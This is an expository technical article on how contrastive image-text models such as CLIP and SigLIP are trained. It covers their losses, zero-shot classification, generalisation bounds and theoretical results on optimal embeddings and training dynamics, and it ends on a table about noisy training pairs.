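# How contrastive training aligns images and text, and what can be guaranteed about generalisation

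## How contrastive image-text training works, and the two questions about it

Contrastive image-text training trains two neural networks, one for pictures and one for text, to produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and a sentence that belong together. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining). OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. Developers have since built CLIP-style networks into image search, text-to-image generators and language models that accept pictures. *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Stuart and Wolf, 2026) surveys these uses before turning to theory.

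### Two encoders and one loss

The image encoder converts a picture into a vector, an ordered list of several hundred numbers or more. The text encoder converts a caption into a vector of the same length, so pictures and captions become points in one joint embedding space. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a large recent example, with 1.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in the image encoder, about 0.5 billion in the text encoder, and vectors of 1,280 numbers. Because neither encoder has access to the other's input, a search engine can compute the vectors of its whole image collection once and compare each new query's vector with the stored ones.

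Both encoders rescale their output vectors to length one, so the vectors differ only in direction. The dot product of two such vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Cross-modal alignment is how much more similar the vectors of an image and its matching text are than those of mismatched pairs.

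Training proceeds in batches. A batch of *N* image-caption pairs yields *N*² combinations of one image with one caption, of which *N* are true pairs and the rest are mismatches, or negatives. CLIP's loss, InfoNCE, turns these combinations into multiple-choice questions in both directions: which of the *N* captions belongs to this image, and which of the *N* images belongs to this caption? Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between image *i* and caption *j*, and let τ be the temperature, a positive number that divides every similarity. In a notation close to that of Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, the loss is

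$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right)$$

Each fraction is a softmax, a formula that converts *N* similarities into *N* probabilities that add up to one. The first fraction is the probability of the true caption given the image, and the second is the probability of the true image given the caption. Training adjusts the parameters of both encoders to lower the loss, which falls as these probabilities rise.

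The image-caption pairs come from the web, so nobody has to label them, but some of the resulting training targets are wrong. InfoNCE treats every caption from another pair in the batch as a wrong match for the image. If a batch contains two photographs of beagles, both captioned "my dog", the loss penalises the similarity between each photograph and the other's caption, even though the caption fits both. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that treating other pairs' captions as wrong is a noisy assumption.

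A small example shows what the temperature does. Take a batch of three pairs in which every true pair has similarity 0.30 and every mismatch has similarity 0.20. At τ = 0.07, the true partner gets the probability

$$\frac{e^{0.30/0.07}}{e^{0.30/0.07}+2e^{0.20/0.07}}=\frac{1}{1+2e^{-0.10/0.07}}\approx 0.68$$

At τ = 0.01 the exponent becomes −10 and the probability exceeds 0.999. The loss drops from 0.39 at τ = 0.07 to about 0.0001, although the vectors are unchanged. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) reports that CLIP learns its temperature along with the encoders, starting at 0.07 and ending at 0.01. The training procedure doesn't allow a lower temperature, so the final value is a limit the designers chose.

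Large batches nearly require a low temperature. Two cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, so at τ = 1 the true caption can outweigh any single negative by at most a factor of e², or about 7.4. Its probability among 32,000 captions is therefore at most about 0.02%. With the similarities from the example and a batch of that size, the true caption's probability is about 0.0001 at τ = 0.07 and 0.41 at τ = 0.01.

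The number of negatives a model needs has to be found by experiment. Zhai and colleagues tried batches from 512 to a million pairs and found that performance levelled off at around 32,000. In their multilingual models, accuracy on the ImageNet test described below rose from 71.6% to 73.2% when the batch size increased from 16,000 to 32,000, and was 73.1% at 240,000. Bolya and colleagues gained 0.6 percentage points on the same test by going from 32,000 to 64,000, which they attribute to the greater chance that a batch contains difficult negatives. However, the same change doubled the number of examples the model saw in training, which could account for some or all of the gain.

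Zhai and colleagues also proposed a different loss, the sigmoid loss, for a model they named SigLIP. It treats each of the *N*² combinations as a separate yes-or-no question (does this caption belong to this image?), so that no combination's term depends on the rest of the batch:

$$L_{\text{sig}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,s_{ij}+b)}}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatch, *t* is the inverse of the temperature, and *b* is a learned offset that starts at −10 because mismatches vastly outnumber true pairs. (The signs follow the paper's pseudocode. Its printed equation gives *b* the opposite sign, which does not fit that starting value.)

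### Zero-shot classification

Nothing in this training involves a fixed list of categories, yet the trained model can sort images into whatever categories a user names. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each prompt into a vector. The image encoder does the same for the picture, and the predicted class is the one whose text vector is most similar. This is zero-shot classification: the user supplies no labelled examples of the task, although the model may well have seen thousands of captioned dogs in training. For an image with vector **f** and classes with text vectors **t**₁ to **t**_C, the probability of class *y* has the same form as in the loss:

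$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{f},\mathbf{t}_y)/\tau)}{\sum_{c=1}^{C}\exp(\cos(\mathbf{f},\mathbf{t}_c)/\tau)}$$

The temperature changes the probability given to the top class, but not which class that is. Many users write several prompts for each class and average the similarities, which usually makes the result less sensitive to wording.

Zero-shot prediction drew attention because of CLIP's result on ImageNet, a standard test of 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2021, CLIP raised the best zero-shot accuracy on this test from 11.5% to 76.2% (Mehta and Harchaoui, 2025, *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*). The earlier figure was from Visual N-Grams, a 2017 system. CLIP had more data, more computing power and newer network designs, so the jump does not measure what the contrastive loss contributed by itself.

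Progress since then has been slower. In February 2025, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, reported 85.0% for a model that combines the sigmoid loss with captioning and other training tasks. Bolya and colleagues reported 85.4% for their largest model that April. CoCa, an older proprietary model that also learns to write captions, scores 86.3%. *GoldiCLIP* (2026) still treats Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 as the state of the art in zero-shot classification. *TIPSv2* (2026) measures ImageNet accuracy the same way CLIP did, by assigning each image to the class with the nearest text vector.

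A model's accuracy can vary widely between tasks. The Perception Encoder model that scores 85.4% on ImageNet reaches 96.9% on breeds of cats and dogs, 78.2% on types of aircraft, 57.6% on guessing the country where someone took a photograph, and 41.1% on a large collection of plant and animal species. Accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. In the comparison in *GoldiCLIP*, a CLIP model trained on 30 million images gets 50.0% on ImageNet, and MetaCLIP, a model of the same family trained on 2.5 billion, gets 72.1%. Someone with a new task and no labels has little way to predict how accurate a model will be on it.

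### Why matching items end up close

Zero-shot classification depends on cross-modal alignment, so the first question is why matching images and texts end up close together, and in what sense they are close.

Contrastive training aligns images and text only in a weak sense. In the example above, true pairs had a similarity of 0.30, or an angle of about 73 degrees, against 78 degrees for the mismatches. Vectors 73 degrees apart point in quite different directions, yet at τ = 0.01 the loss is almost zero, because the softmax depends only on differences between similarities. If every similarity in the batch rose by 0.5, the common factor would cancel from the top and bottom of each fraction and the loss would not change. (In the sigmoid loss, the learned offset *b* can absorb the same shift.) InfoNCE directly enforces only that a true pair be closer than its negatives, by a margin that the temperature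 sets. Trained models display a modality gap, with image vectors and text vectors in separate regions of the space.

The "why" question has several parts, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is which arrangements of vectors minimise the loss, and the second is whether two separate encoders are flexible enough to produce them. Stuart and Wolf study only the second, deliberately setting aside whether training finds a good arrangement and whether a finite sample is enough to identify it. A full account would also specify which information the encoders keep, since an image and its caption share some information (there is a dog) and each has information of its own (the exact shade of the grass).

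Low loss on the training pairs is not enough to show that the networks will match new images with suitable text. Large enough networks could, in principle, memorise which caption goes with which image and assign each pair its own arbitrary direction. The training loss would be tiny, but the direction assigned to a new photograph of a dog would be unrelated to those of captions about dogs.

### What can be proved about new data

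The second question is what anyone can prove about performance on data outside the training set. The usual form of an answer is a generalisation bound, a proved upper limit on error on new data that holds under stated assumptions. A simple version covers a list of *K* possible models, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and *n* examples drawn independently from one source. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, every model on the list satisfies

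$$\text{error on new data}\;\le\;\text{error on the sample}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln K+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose first that *K* is 1, so there is one finished classifier and a test set that was not used to develop it. Perception Encoder's error on the 50,000 ImageNet photographs is 14.6%. With δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.5 percentage points, and the bound puts the error on further photographs from the same source at no more than about 15.2%. This bound is tight and useful, but it assumes that the classifier is independent of the test set. That was not strictly true here, because Bolya and colleagues tracked accuracy on these photographs while tuning their training recipe. The bound also does not apply to photographs from other sources.

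For a guarantee from the training data alone, the list must include every model that training could have produced. Perception Encoder has roughly 2.35 billion parameters; at 16 bits each, *K* is 2 to the power of 37.6 billion. The training set contains 5.4 billion pairs. For an error that each pair either commits or does not, such as having a similarity below a fixed threshold, the square root is about 1.55, so the bound limits the error to its training value plus 155 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but carries no information. Counting parameters is a crude way to measure how many models were possible, and a useful bound for a network of this size needs a subtler measure.

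Bounds also differ in what they are about, and papers on CLIP use the word "generalisation" for at least three targets.

The kind of generalisation closest to training is to new image-caption pairs from the same distribution. It can be measured by the contrastive loss or by how often the model picks the right match. Classical learning theory fits this case best, although InfoNCE complicates the analysis because each pair's loss depends on the other pairs in its batch.

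Generalising to a new classification task is harder, since both the data and the question change. Mehta and Harchaoui distinguish three distributions: the images and captions used in pretraining, the images and labels used in evaluation, and the prompts a user writes to link labels to text. They point out that internet images are distributed differently from those in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of ten everyday classes. Such a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. A guarantee about the loss on web pairs applies to the classification task only under further assumptions about how the three distributions are related. For example, a model could match captions perfectly and still fail because the prompt "a photo of a crane" could mean the bird or the machine.

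The last target is a model adapted without labels, where the classifier is no longer fixed because it has been changed using unlabelled images, class names or both. We can measure the objective used for adaptation, such as the confidence of the predictions, but we can't measure the error without labels, and confidence may rise while accuracy falls. A guarantee would have to relate the objective to the error. To be useful in practice, it should also compare the adapted model with the original.

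### Four settings of adaptation without labels

The guarantees that can be proved for an adapted model depend on the data available for adapting it. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels*, a survey by Dong, Sheng and colleagues (August 2025), groups adaptation methods by the unlabelled images available to them. The table describes the survey's four settings, using the task of sorting wildlife camera photographs as an example.

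| Setting | What the method has | In the wildlife example |
|---|---|---|
| Data-free transfer | Class names, and no images from the task | The list of species |
| Unsupervised domain transfer | A large, fixed collection of unlabelled images from the task, before the model goes into use | Last year's unsorted archive |
| Episodic test-time adaptation | One batch of test images, with each batch handled independently | Tonight's photographs, then a fresh start tomorrow |
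| Online test-time adaptation | A stream of small batches, with knowledge carried over from earlier ones | Each night's photographs, with adjustments that accumulate over the season |

The boundaries between the settings are a little less strict than they appear in the table. Some data-free methods use images retrieved from other collections or generated synthetically, but none from the task itself. Most methods in every setting also assume that each test image belongs to one of the named classes, but a camera in a forest will soon photograph something outside them.

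The settings pose different problems for proving a bound. Data-free transfer provides no sample of the new images, so any bound must rely on assumptions about how class names relate to pictures. An archive of thousands of photographs allows a good estimate of what the new images look like, but not of their labels. Episodic adaptation may have only a single image to use. In the online setting, an early mistake can influence later updates, so the order in which images arrive may matter, and a proof that treats each batch separately would not account for this.

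Dong and colleagues put theory first in their list of open problems. They wrote that research had concentrated on building effective methods and that rigorous analysis was still lacking. They called for formal generalisation guarantees, and for a description of the joint embedding space that would explain how cross-modal alignment emerges. Their criticism applies more to adaptation than to pretraining, on which theorists had been publishing proofs for some years. The literature that Stuart and Wolf review includes 2023 results on CLIP's training dynamics and zero-shot transfer. Yet Stuart and Wolf, writing a year after Dong and colleagues' survey, judged that a complete theoretical understanding of contrastive learning "remains elusive".

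## What the training loss rewards at its optimum

One way to study contrastive training is to ignore the training process, assume that each image and text can be given any unit vector, and work out which vectors minimise the loss. Theorists have reached answers that look quite different, mainly because they made different assumptions about the temperature, the number of negatives and the number of dimensions.

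### Alignment and uniformity

The best-known answer comes from Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. They studied a single image encoder *f*. Their true pairs were two random variations of one picture, such as two crops, and their negatives were other pictures. They measured two properties of the vectors:

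$$L_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^{+})\rVert^{\alpha},\qquad L_{\text{uniform}}=\log\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{-k\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^{2}}$$

Here 𝔼 is an average, *x* and *x*⁺ are the two halves of a true pair, *x* and *x*′ are two pictures drawn independently, and α and *k* are positive constants. The alignment loss is zero when the two vectors in every true pair are identical. The uniformity loss is lowest when the vectors are spread evenly over the sphere, because any two vectors add a penalty that shrinks as they move apart.

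Wang and Isola then proved that InfoNCE pursues both properties when there are very many negatives. With *M* negatives the loss grows like log *M*, so they subtracted that amount. For a fixed temperature τ, as *M* goes to infinity, the remainder tends to

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^{+})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x^{-}}\,e^{f(x^{-})\cdot f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

where *x*⁻ is a random negative. Perfect alignment minimises the first term, and perfect uniformity minimises the second if any encoder can achieve it. The distance from the limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*M*, up to a constant factor. That factor can be large at a low temperature. At τ = 0.01, the exponential inside the average can lie anywhere between e⁻¹⁰⁰ and e¹⁰⁰, so a few rare negatives can dominate it.

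In experiments on standard image and text datasets, Wang and Isola found that both measures correlated closely with accuracy on later tasks. Encoders trained to optimise only these two measures did about as well as contrastively trained ones, or better.

However, the two properties can conflict. On a finite set of pictures, perfect alignment maps each picture to a single point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere evenly. Captions make the conflict worse. The caption "Sunday afternoon" may accompany a dog in one pair and a cat in another, so perfect alignment would put the dog, the cat and the caption at the same point. Enough such links would put every picture and caption at that point. The theorem identifies what minimises each term separately, but not what minimises their sum when the two conflict.

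### The best score when nothing restricts it

A different line of theory does identify the compromise, using similarities instead of vectors. It replaces the similarity divided by τ with an unrestricted score *S*(*x*, *y*), which can be any number for any image *x* and text *y*. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) derives the score that minimises InfoNCE.

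Take an image *x* and a list of *N* captions. One is its true caption, drawn with probability *p*(*y*|*x*), and the others come at random from all captions, each with probability *p*(*y*). The true caption is equally likely to be anywhere in the list. If it is caption *j*, the probability of seeing this particular list is *p*(*y*ⱼ|*x*) times the product of *p*(*y*ᵢ) over all the other captions. Bayes' rule turns these *N* numbers into the probability that caption *j* is the true one. Dividing top and bottom by the product of all the *p*(*y*ᵢ) gives

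$$q^{*}(j)=\frac{r(x,y_j)}{\sum_{k}r(x,y_k)},\qquad r(x,y)=\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The ratio *r* is how much more often the image and text occur together than they would if they were independent.

The image-to-text half of InfoNCE is lowest only when the softmax probabilities equal these true probabilities. For any two captions *y* and *y*′, that requires

$$S(x,y)-S(x,y')=\log r(x,y)-\log r(x,y')$$

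So *S*(*x*, *y*) must equal log *r*(*x*, *y*) plus some amount *c*(*x*) that may depend on the image but not on the caption. This amount cancels in the softmax. The text-to-image half leads in the same way to log *r*(*x*, *y*) plus an amount *d*(*y*) that depends only on the caption. Both can hold only if *c*(*x*) = *d*(*y*) for every image and caption, which makes them a single constant *C*:

$$S^{*}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+C$$

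The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the image and the text. The ideal score doesn't depend on the number of negatives, so it is the same for a batch of two as for a batch of 32,000. *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* notes a precedent from 2014, when Levy and Goldberg found that the dot products of word vectors approximate a table of pointwise mutual information.

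Suppose there are two equally common types of image and two equally common types of caption. If images and captions were independent, each combination would have probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| | Caption about a dog | Caption about a cat |
|---|---|---|
| **Photo of a dog** | probability 0.4, score log 1.6 ≈ 0.47 | probability 0.1, score log 0.4 ≈ −0.92 |
| **Photo of a cat** | probability 0.1, score log 0.4 ≈ −0.92 | probability 0.4, score log 1.6 ≈ 0.47 |

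Given a dog photo and one caption of each type, the softmax of these scores assigns the dog caption a probability of 1.6/(1.6 + 0.4) = 0.8, which is correct because 80% of dog photos come with a dog caption. The lowest possible loss here is above zero because even a perfect model cannot predict which dog photos come with a cat caption.

The ideal scores do not determine the vectors. Take τ = 1 and put all the vectors in a plane. In one arrangement, dog photos and dog captions share one direction, and cat photos and cat captions share another, about 113 degrees away. Matching types then have similarity 1 and the others −0.39. In a second arrangement, the photo vectors point at 90 and −90 degrees and their matching captions at 44 and −44 degrees, which gives similarities of 0.69 and −0.69. The difference is 1.39, or log 4, in both cases, so both arrangements reach the lowest possible loss,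 even though matching photos and captions coincide in the first and are 46 degrees apart in the second. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the similarities would need to differ by only 0.014 to reach that loss.

Gupta and colleagues also studied how much the ideal scores depend on the dataset. They proved that if two datasets are filtered from one common source, and the filters select images and texts independently of each other, the ideal scores for the two datasets differ only by a constant. Independent selection is a strong assumption, because a filter that discards pairs whose caption does not fit the image would violate it.

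### Why more mutual information is not enough

Averaging the pointwise mutual information over true pairs gives the mutual information, which measures how much information an image and its text carry about each other. In the example it is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19. Many researchers have explained contrastive learning as maximising mutual information, because log *N* minus the InfoNCE loss is a lower bound on it when the negatives are independent random draws. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) proves that this bound is never exact for any finite number of samples.

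A more basic objection is that mutual information does not depend on how the vectors encode their contents. An encoder that scrambles its input reversibly loses no information. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an encoder that compresses each image into a PNG file. This preserves all the information, but a simple classifier would probably do worse on the compressed bits than on the original pixels.

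"On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning" tested whether mutual information determines how useful the learned vectors are, using the top and bottom halves of handwritten digits as pairs. A linear classifier, which can only add up weighted inputs, identified about 85% of digits from the pixels of the top half. The experiments then used invertible encoders, which keep the mutual information at its maximum whatever their parameters. Training these encoders with InfoNCE still raised the classifier's accuracy. Training the same kind of encoder to make the classifier fail pushed accuracy below that of raw pixels, with the mutual information still at its maximum.

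The form of the networks did affect accuracy. A flexible scoring network gave a tighter bound on mutual information than a simple product of the two vectors, but led to worse features. Of two types of encoder trained to the same value of the bound, the convolutional network, a design suited to images, gave clearly better features than a generic one. These were small experiments on digits, without captions. However, the argument about reversible scrambling applies to any kind of data, so high mutual information cannot by itself explain why CLIP's vectors are useful. The restriction to inner products of two separately computed vectors may be part of the explanation.

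### What two separate encoders can express

Stuart and Wolf proved in August 2026 that, even with that restriction, a two-encoder model can produce the ideal score for two modalities, or kinds of data. Under mild conditions on the data, a CLIP-style model can approximate any joint distribution of images and texts as closely as one likes, if the encoders are flexible enough, the vectors have enough dimensions and the temperature is adjustable.

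The proof uses the classical fact that a continuous function of two variables can be approximated by a sum of products, each multiplying a function of the first variable by a function of the second. An inner product of an image vector and a text vector is such a sum, with one product per dimension. Because the vectors have unit length, the scores must lie between −1/τ and 1/τ, but lowering τ widens this range as far as necessary.

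"Enough dimensions" can mean more dimensions than the data have. In Stuart and Wolf's example, an "image" is one number *u* between −1 and 1, a "text" is another such number *v*, and the ideal score is

$$\cos(\pi(u-v))+\cos(2\pi(u-v))$$

Since cos(*a* − *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* + sin *a* sin *b*, this is a sum of four products, which four-dimensional vectors can express exactly. With three dimensions or fewer, the error stays above a fixed amount however large the encoders are, even though an image and a text together consist of only two numbers.

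A real model's vectors have a fixed number of dimensions, *d*, which limits the scores it can produce. Gupta and colleagues point out that in a table of these scores for many images and texts, every row is a weighted combination of at most *d* + 1 basic rows, counting one for the constant. A table of pointwise mutual information for billions of pairs could need far more. So in general, a trained model can only approximate the ideal score. Stuart and Wolf leave open how the error depends on *d*.

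With three or more modalities, the usual approach of adding up the similarities of all pairs cannot capture some dependences, even with unlimited embedding dimensions. Suppose a light is red or blue, a tone is high or low, and a text reads "same" when red goes with high or blue with low, and "different" otherwise. If all four combinations of light and tone are equally common, the text is independent of the light and independent of the tone, but the two together determine it. A sum of pairwise scores cannot represent this three-way dependence. Stuart and Wolf proved the general result using a similar interaction. They also proved that the sum can match the distribution of each modality given any one other.

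Their remedy, Hadamard-CLIP, multiplies the vectors of all modalities dimension by dimension and takes a weighted sum. It can approximate any joint distribution and still allows a search engine to store its vectors in advance. The survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) reports that pairwise CLIP also failed in experiments on synthetic tasks of this kind, which Koutoupis and colleagues solved by adding a term for the combined modalities.

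### Every configuration with zero loss

If each of the *N* images in the training set occurs once, with its own caption, a true pair has probability 1/*N* and the ratio *r* is *N*. A mismatched pair never occurs, so its ratio is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity. No finite score can reach this ideal, but lowering the temperature can bring the score ever closer. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) identifies exactly which arrangements of vectors allow the loss to fall to zero in this way.

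For the sigmoid loss with a trainable temperature and offset, the condition is that a single threshold θ separates the true pairs from all the mismatches. With $s_{ij}$ again the similarity of image *i* and caption *j*, there must be a margin *m* such that

$$s_{ii}\ge\theta+m\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad s_{ij}\le\theta-m\ \text{ whenever } i\ne j$$

If *m* is positive, training can set the offset so that the decision threshold is at θ, then raise the inverse temperature *t*. Each of the *N*² terms in the loss is at most log(1 + e^(−*tm*)), so they all tend to zero as *t* grows. Conversely, if the loss tends to zero, any arrangement the vectors converge to must satisfy the condition, possibly with a margin of zero.

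InfoNCE requires less, because it compares similarities only within a row or a column of the table. Its image-to-text half needs a separate threshold for each row, meaning that each image must be more similar to its own caption than to any other. The text-to-image half adds the same requirement for columns. The following similarities satisfy InfoNCE but not the sigmoid loss:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 | Caption 3 |
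|---|---|---|---|
| **Image 1 (beagle on a beach)** | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| **Image 2 (beagle on a sofa)** | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| **Image 3 (abstract painting)** | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Every true pair has the highest value in its row and its column, so the InfoNCE loss goes to zero as the temperature falls. But the painting and its caption have a similarity of 0.15, below the 0.25 between the first beagle and the second beagle's caption, so no single threshold can accept the correct pair and reject the mismatched one.

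With either loss, a zero-loss arrangement with a positive margin gives perfect retrieval on the training pairs: the most similar caption to each image is its own. Partners need not be close for this. A special case of Bangachev and colleagues' construction starts from any *N* different unit vectors **x**₁ to **x**_N. Multiply each by √½, then append the coordinate +√½ to form the image vector and −√½ to form the caption vector. Each true pair has similarity ½ − ½ = 0, and each mismatch has similarity ½ **x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ − ½, which is below zero. Every image is at right angles to its own caption, yet retrieval never fails. (For some zero-loss arrangements they also proved that a plane separates the images from nearly all the texts, which bears on the modality gap.)

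Trained models only approximate this ideal. Bangachev and colleagues measured eight SigLIP models on ImageNet. In one of the largest, 95% of true pairs had a similarity above 0.077, and 95% of mismatched pairs had a similarity below 0.049. The researchers describe such models as satisfying the condition up to a small error. But with 1,000 class descriptions, the other 5% of mismatched pairs amounts to about 50 wrong descriptions for the average image.

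Their theorem for imperfect training also has a demanding condition. For a training set of a billion pairs and batches of 64,000, it guarantees correct retrieval for about 97.6% of the images if the summed sigmoid loss of an average batch is at most 0.07. That sum covers some four billion combinations of image and caption, and web data with duplicate or wrong captions would rule out such a low loss.

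### Far more pairs than dimensions

Earlier results on optimal arrangements assume conditions that real models never meet. In *Analysis of Using Sigmoid Loss for Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Chang and Sohn (2024) assumed a fixed temperature and at least as many dimensions as pairs. Lu and Steinerberger had shown in 2022 that, with that many dimensions, the InfoNCE optimum is a simplex, in which the image and text vectors of each pair coincide and all the pairs are equally far apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Lee and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss has the same optimum when *t* is large enough, but that below a threshold all the image vectors point one way and all the text vectors point the opposite way, which is useless for retrieval.

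A simplex of *N* points needs *N* − 1 dimensions, so CLIP's 400 million pairs would require about 400 million. Wang and Isola instead consider the limit of infinitely many negatives in a fixed number of dimensions. SigLIP 2 lies between these extremes, with roughly 10¹⁰ pairs and 10³ dimensions according to Bangachev and colleagues. That is far too many pairs for a simplex. But the number of directions that can be kept at least a fixed angle apart grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and 10¹⁰ is far smaller than 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

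Their bounds put the largest possible number of pairs in *d* dimensions between about 2^(0.37*d*) and 2^(0.73*d*) when *d* is large, for a threshold of 0 and a margin of 0.1. With those settings, true pairs have similarities of at least 0.1 and mismatches have similarities of at most −0.1. At 1,000 dimensions, even the lower bound is about 2^370, far more than 10¹⁰, which is about 2^33. So a shortage of dimensions does not by itself force a model to confuse its training pairs, and many different arrangements can separate them.

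Training may not find one of these arrangements even though they exist, and Bangachev and colleagues proved nothing about the training process. In their experiments on synthetic data, Adam, a standard training algorithm, usually found a separating arrangement when the temperature and offset were trainable. When they fixed *t* at a high value from the start, Adam failed to find one, even though arrangements with almost zero loss existed.

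Zero loss on the training pairs also does not rule out memorisation. If we start with a zero-loss arrangement and give each image-caption pair the two vectors that belonged to another pair, the loss stays at zero and the measures of alignment and uniformity do not change, but two photographs of beagles that were neighbours may now be at opposite ends of the space. Pointwise mutual information does specify a score for new pairs, but calculating it requires the probabilities of all images and texts, which a finite training set does not supply.

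## How training reaches a shared space in simplified models

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, starts from random parameters and repeatedly moves them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Many arrangements of vectors have almost zero loss, so the one a model ends up with depends on the path its parameters take during training. Nobody can analyse this path exactly for a network of CLIP's size, so theorists have proved results for single-layer encoders trained on data generated from a formula.

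### Linear encoders and singular values

In *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data*, Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues (2023) studied the simplest kind of encoder, which multiplies its input by a matrix. An image with features *x* gets the vector *Gx*, and a caption with features *y* gets *Hy*. Their similarity is the inner product of these vectors, which are not rescaled to length one.

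Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability the model gives to matching image *i* with caption *j*, averaged over the two directions of InfoNCE. Raising the similarity of a true pair lowers the loss in proportion to $1-P_{ii}$, and raising the similarity of a mismatch increases it in proportion to $P_{ij}$. Every similarity has the form $x_i^\top G^\top H y_j$, so a single matrix collects all these effects on the encoders:

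$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(1-P_{ii})\,x_i y_i^\top-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\neq j}P_{ij}\,x_i y_j^\top$$

A gradient step adds a multiple of $HS^\top$ to *G* and a multiple of $GS$ to *H*.

An ordinary cross-covariance matrix measures how strongly each image feature varies with each text feature. The matrix *S* is a contrastive version that adds up the true pairs and subtracts the mismatches, with the largest weights on the combinations the model gets most wrong. In the earlier batch of three, true pairs have a similarity of 0.30 and mismatches 0.20. At τ = 0.07, each true pair has weight 0.32 and each mismatch 0.16. At τ = 0.01, all the weights are below 0.0001, so the batch hardly changes the encoders.

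A singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any such matrix into pairs of directions, one among the image features and one among the text features, and gives each pair a strength, called its singular value. Nakada and colleagues added a penalty on large values of $G^\top H$ and proved that, for a fixed *S*, the best encoders with *d*-dimensional vectors keep only the *d* strongest pairs. Each training step moves the encoders towards the SVD of the current *S*, which then changes because the probabilities have changed. Nakada and colleagues describe this more loosely, as performing an SVD at each step.

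Suppose the images and captions share two directions, one separating dogs from cats with strength 0.8 and one separating day from night with strength 0.3, and the embedding has only one dimension. Each encoder then has two weights, $g_1, g_2$ for images and $h_1, h_2$ for text. Hold *S* fixed, set the penalty's coefficient to 1 and start all four weights at 0.01. By symmetry $g_1=h_1$ and $g_2=h_2$ throughout, and

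$$\frac{d}{dt}\log g_1=0.8-(g_1^2+g_2^2),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log g_2=0.3-(g_1^2+g_2^2)$$

The ratio $g_1/g_2$ therefore grows as $e^{0.5t}$ and reaches 148 at *t* = 10. The first weight settles where $g_1^2=0.8$, after which the second shrinks towards zero. The trained encoders distinguish dogs from cats, but a day photo and a night photo of the same dog get the same vector. With a two-dimensional embedding, the best encoders would keep both directions, at strengths 0.8 and 0.3.

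### Wrong pairs and missing pairs

Nakada and colleagues used this account to study wrong captions. In their data model, the same few hidden numbers determine the features of an image and its true caption, with separate noise added to each. A fraction η of the training pairs are correct, and in the rest the caption is unrelated to the image. Their theorem is for a linear loss, which removes the logarithm and exponentials from InfoNCE and so fixes the weights in *S*. According to *TRACER* (2026), theorists often make this simplification because it allows exact solutions. With *n* pairs, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to 1/(η√*n*), apart from a logarithmic factor. If half the captions are wrong, it therefore takes four times as many pairs to get the same bound as with clean data.

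In their experiment, nonlinear networks were less tolerant of pairing errors. They treated handwritten digits and pictures of clothing as the two modalities, with 500 images of each, and paired every digit with all the clothing of a corresponding class. Then they randomly deleted some correct pairs and added wrong ones. They tested the model by finding the most similar digit for each new clothing image and checking whether the classes matched, which would happen 10% of the time by chance. The shares of correct pairs below follow from their procedure.

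| Rate of deletion and addition | Share of training pairs that are correct | Accuracy | Accuracy after an algorithm removed suspect pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 68.4% | 67.5% |
| 20% | 31% | 62.8% | 67.2% |
| 30% | 21% | 15.9% | 66.2% |

The theorem assumes one true caption per image and does not specify its constant, so the table does not contradict it. Still, the formula gives no reason to expect such a sudden drop.

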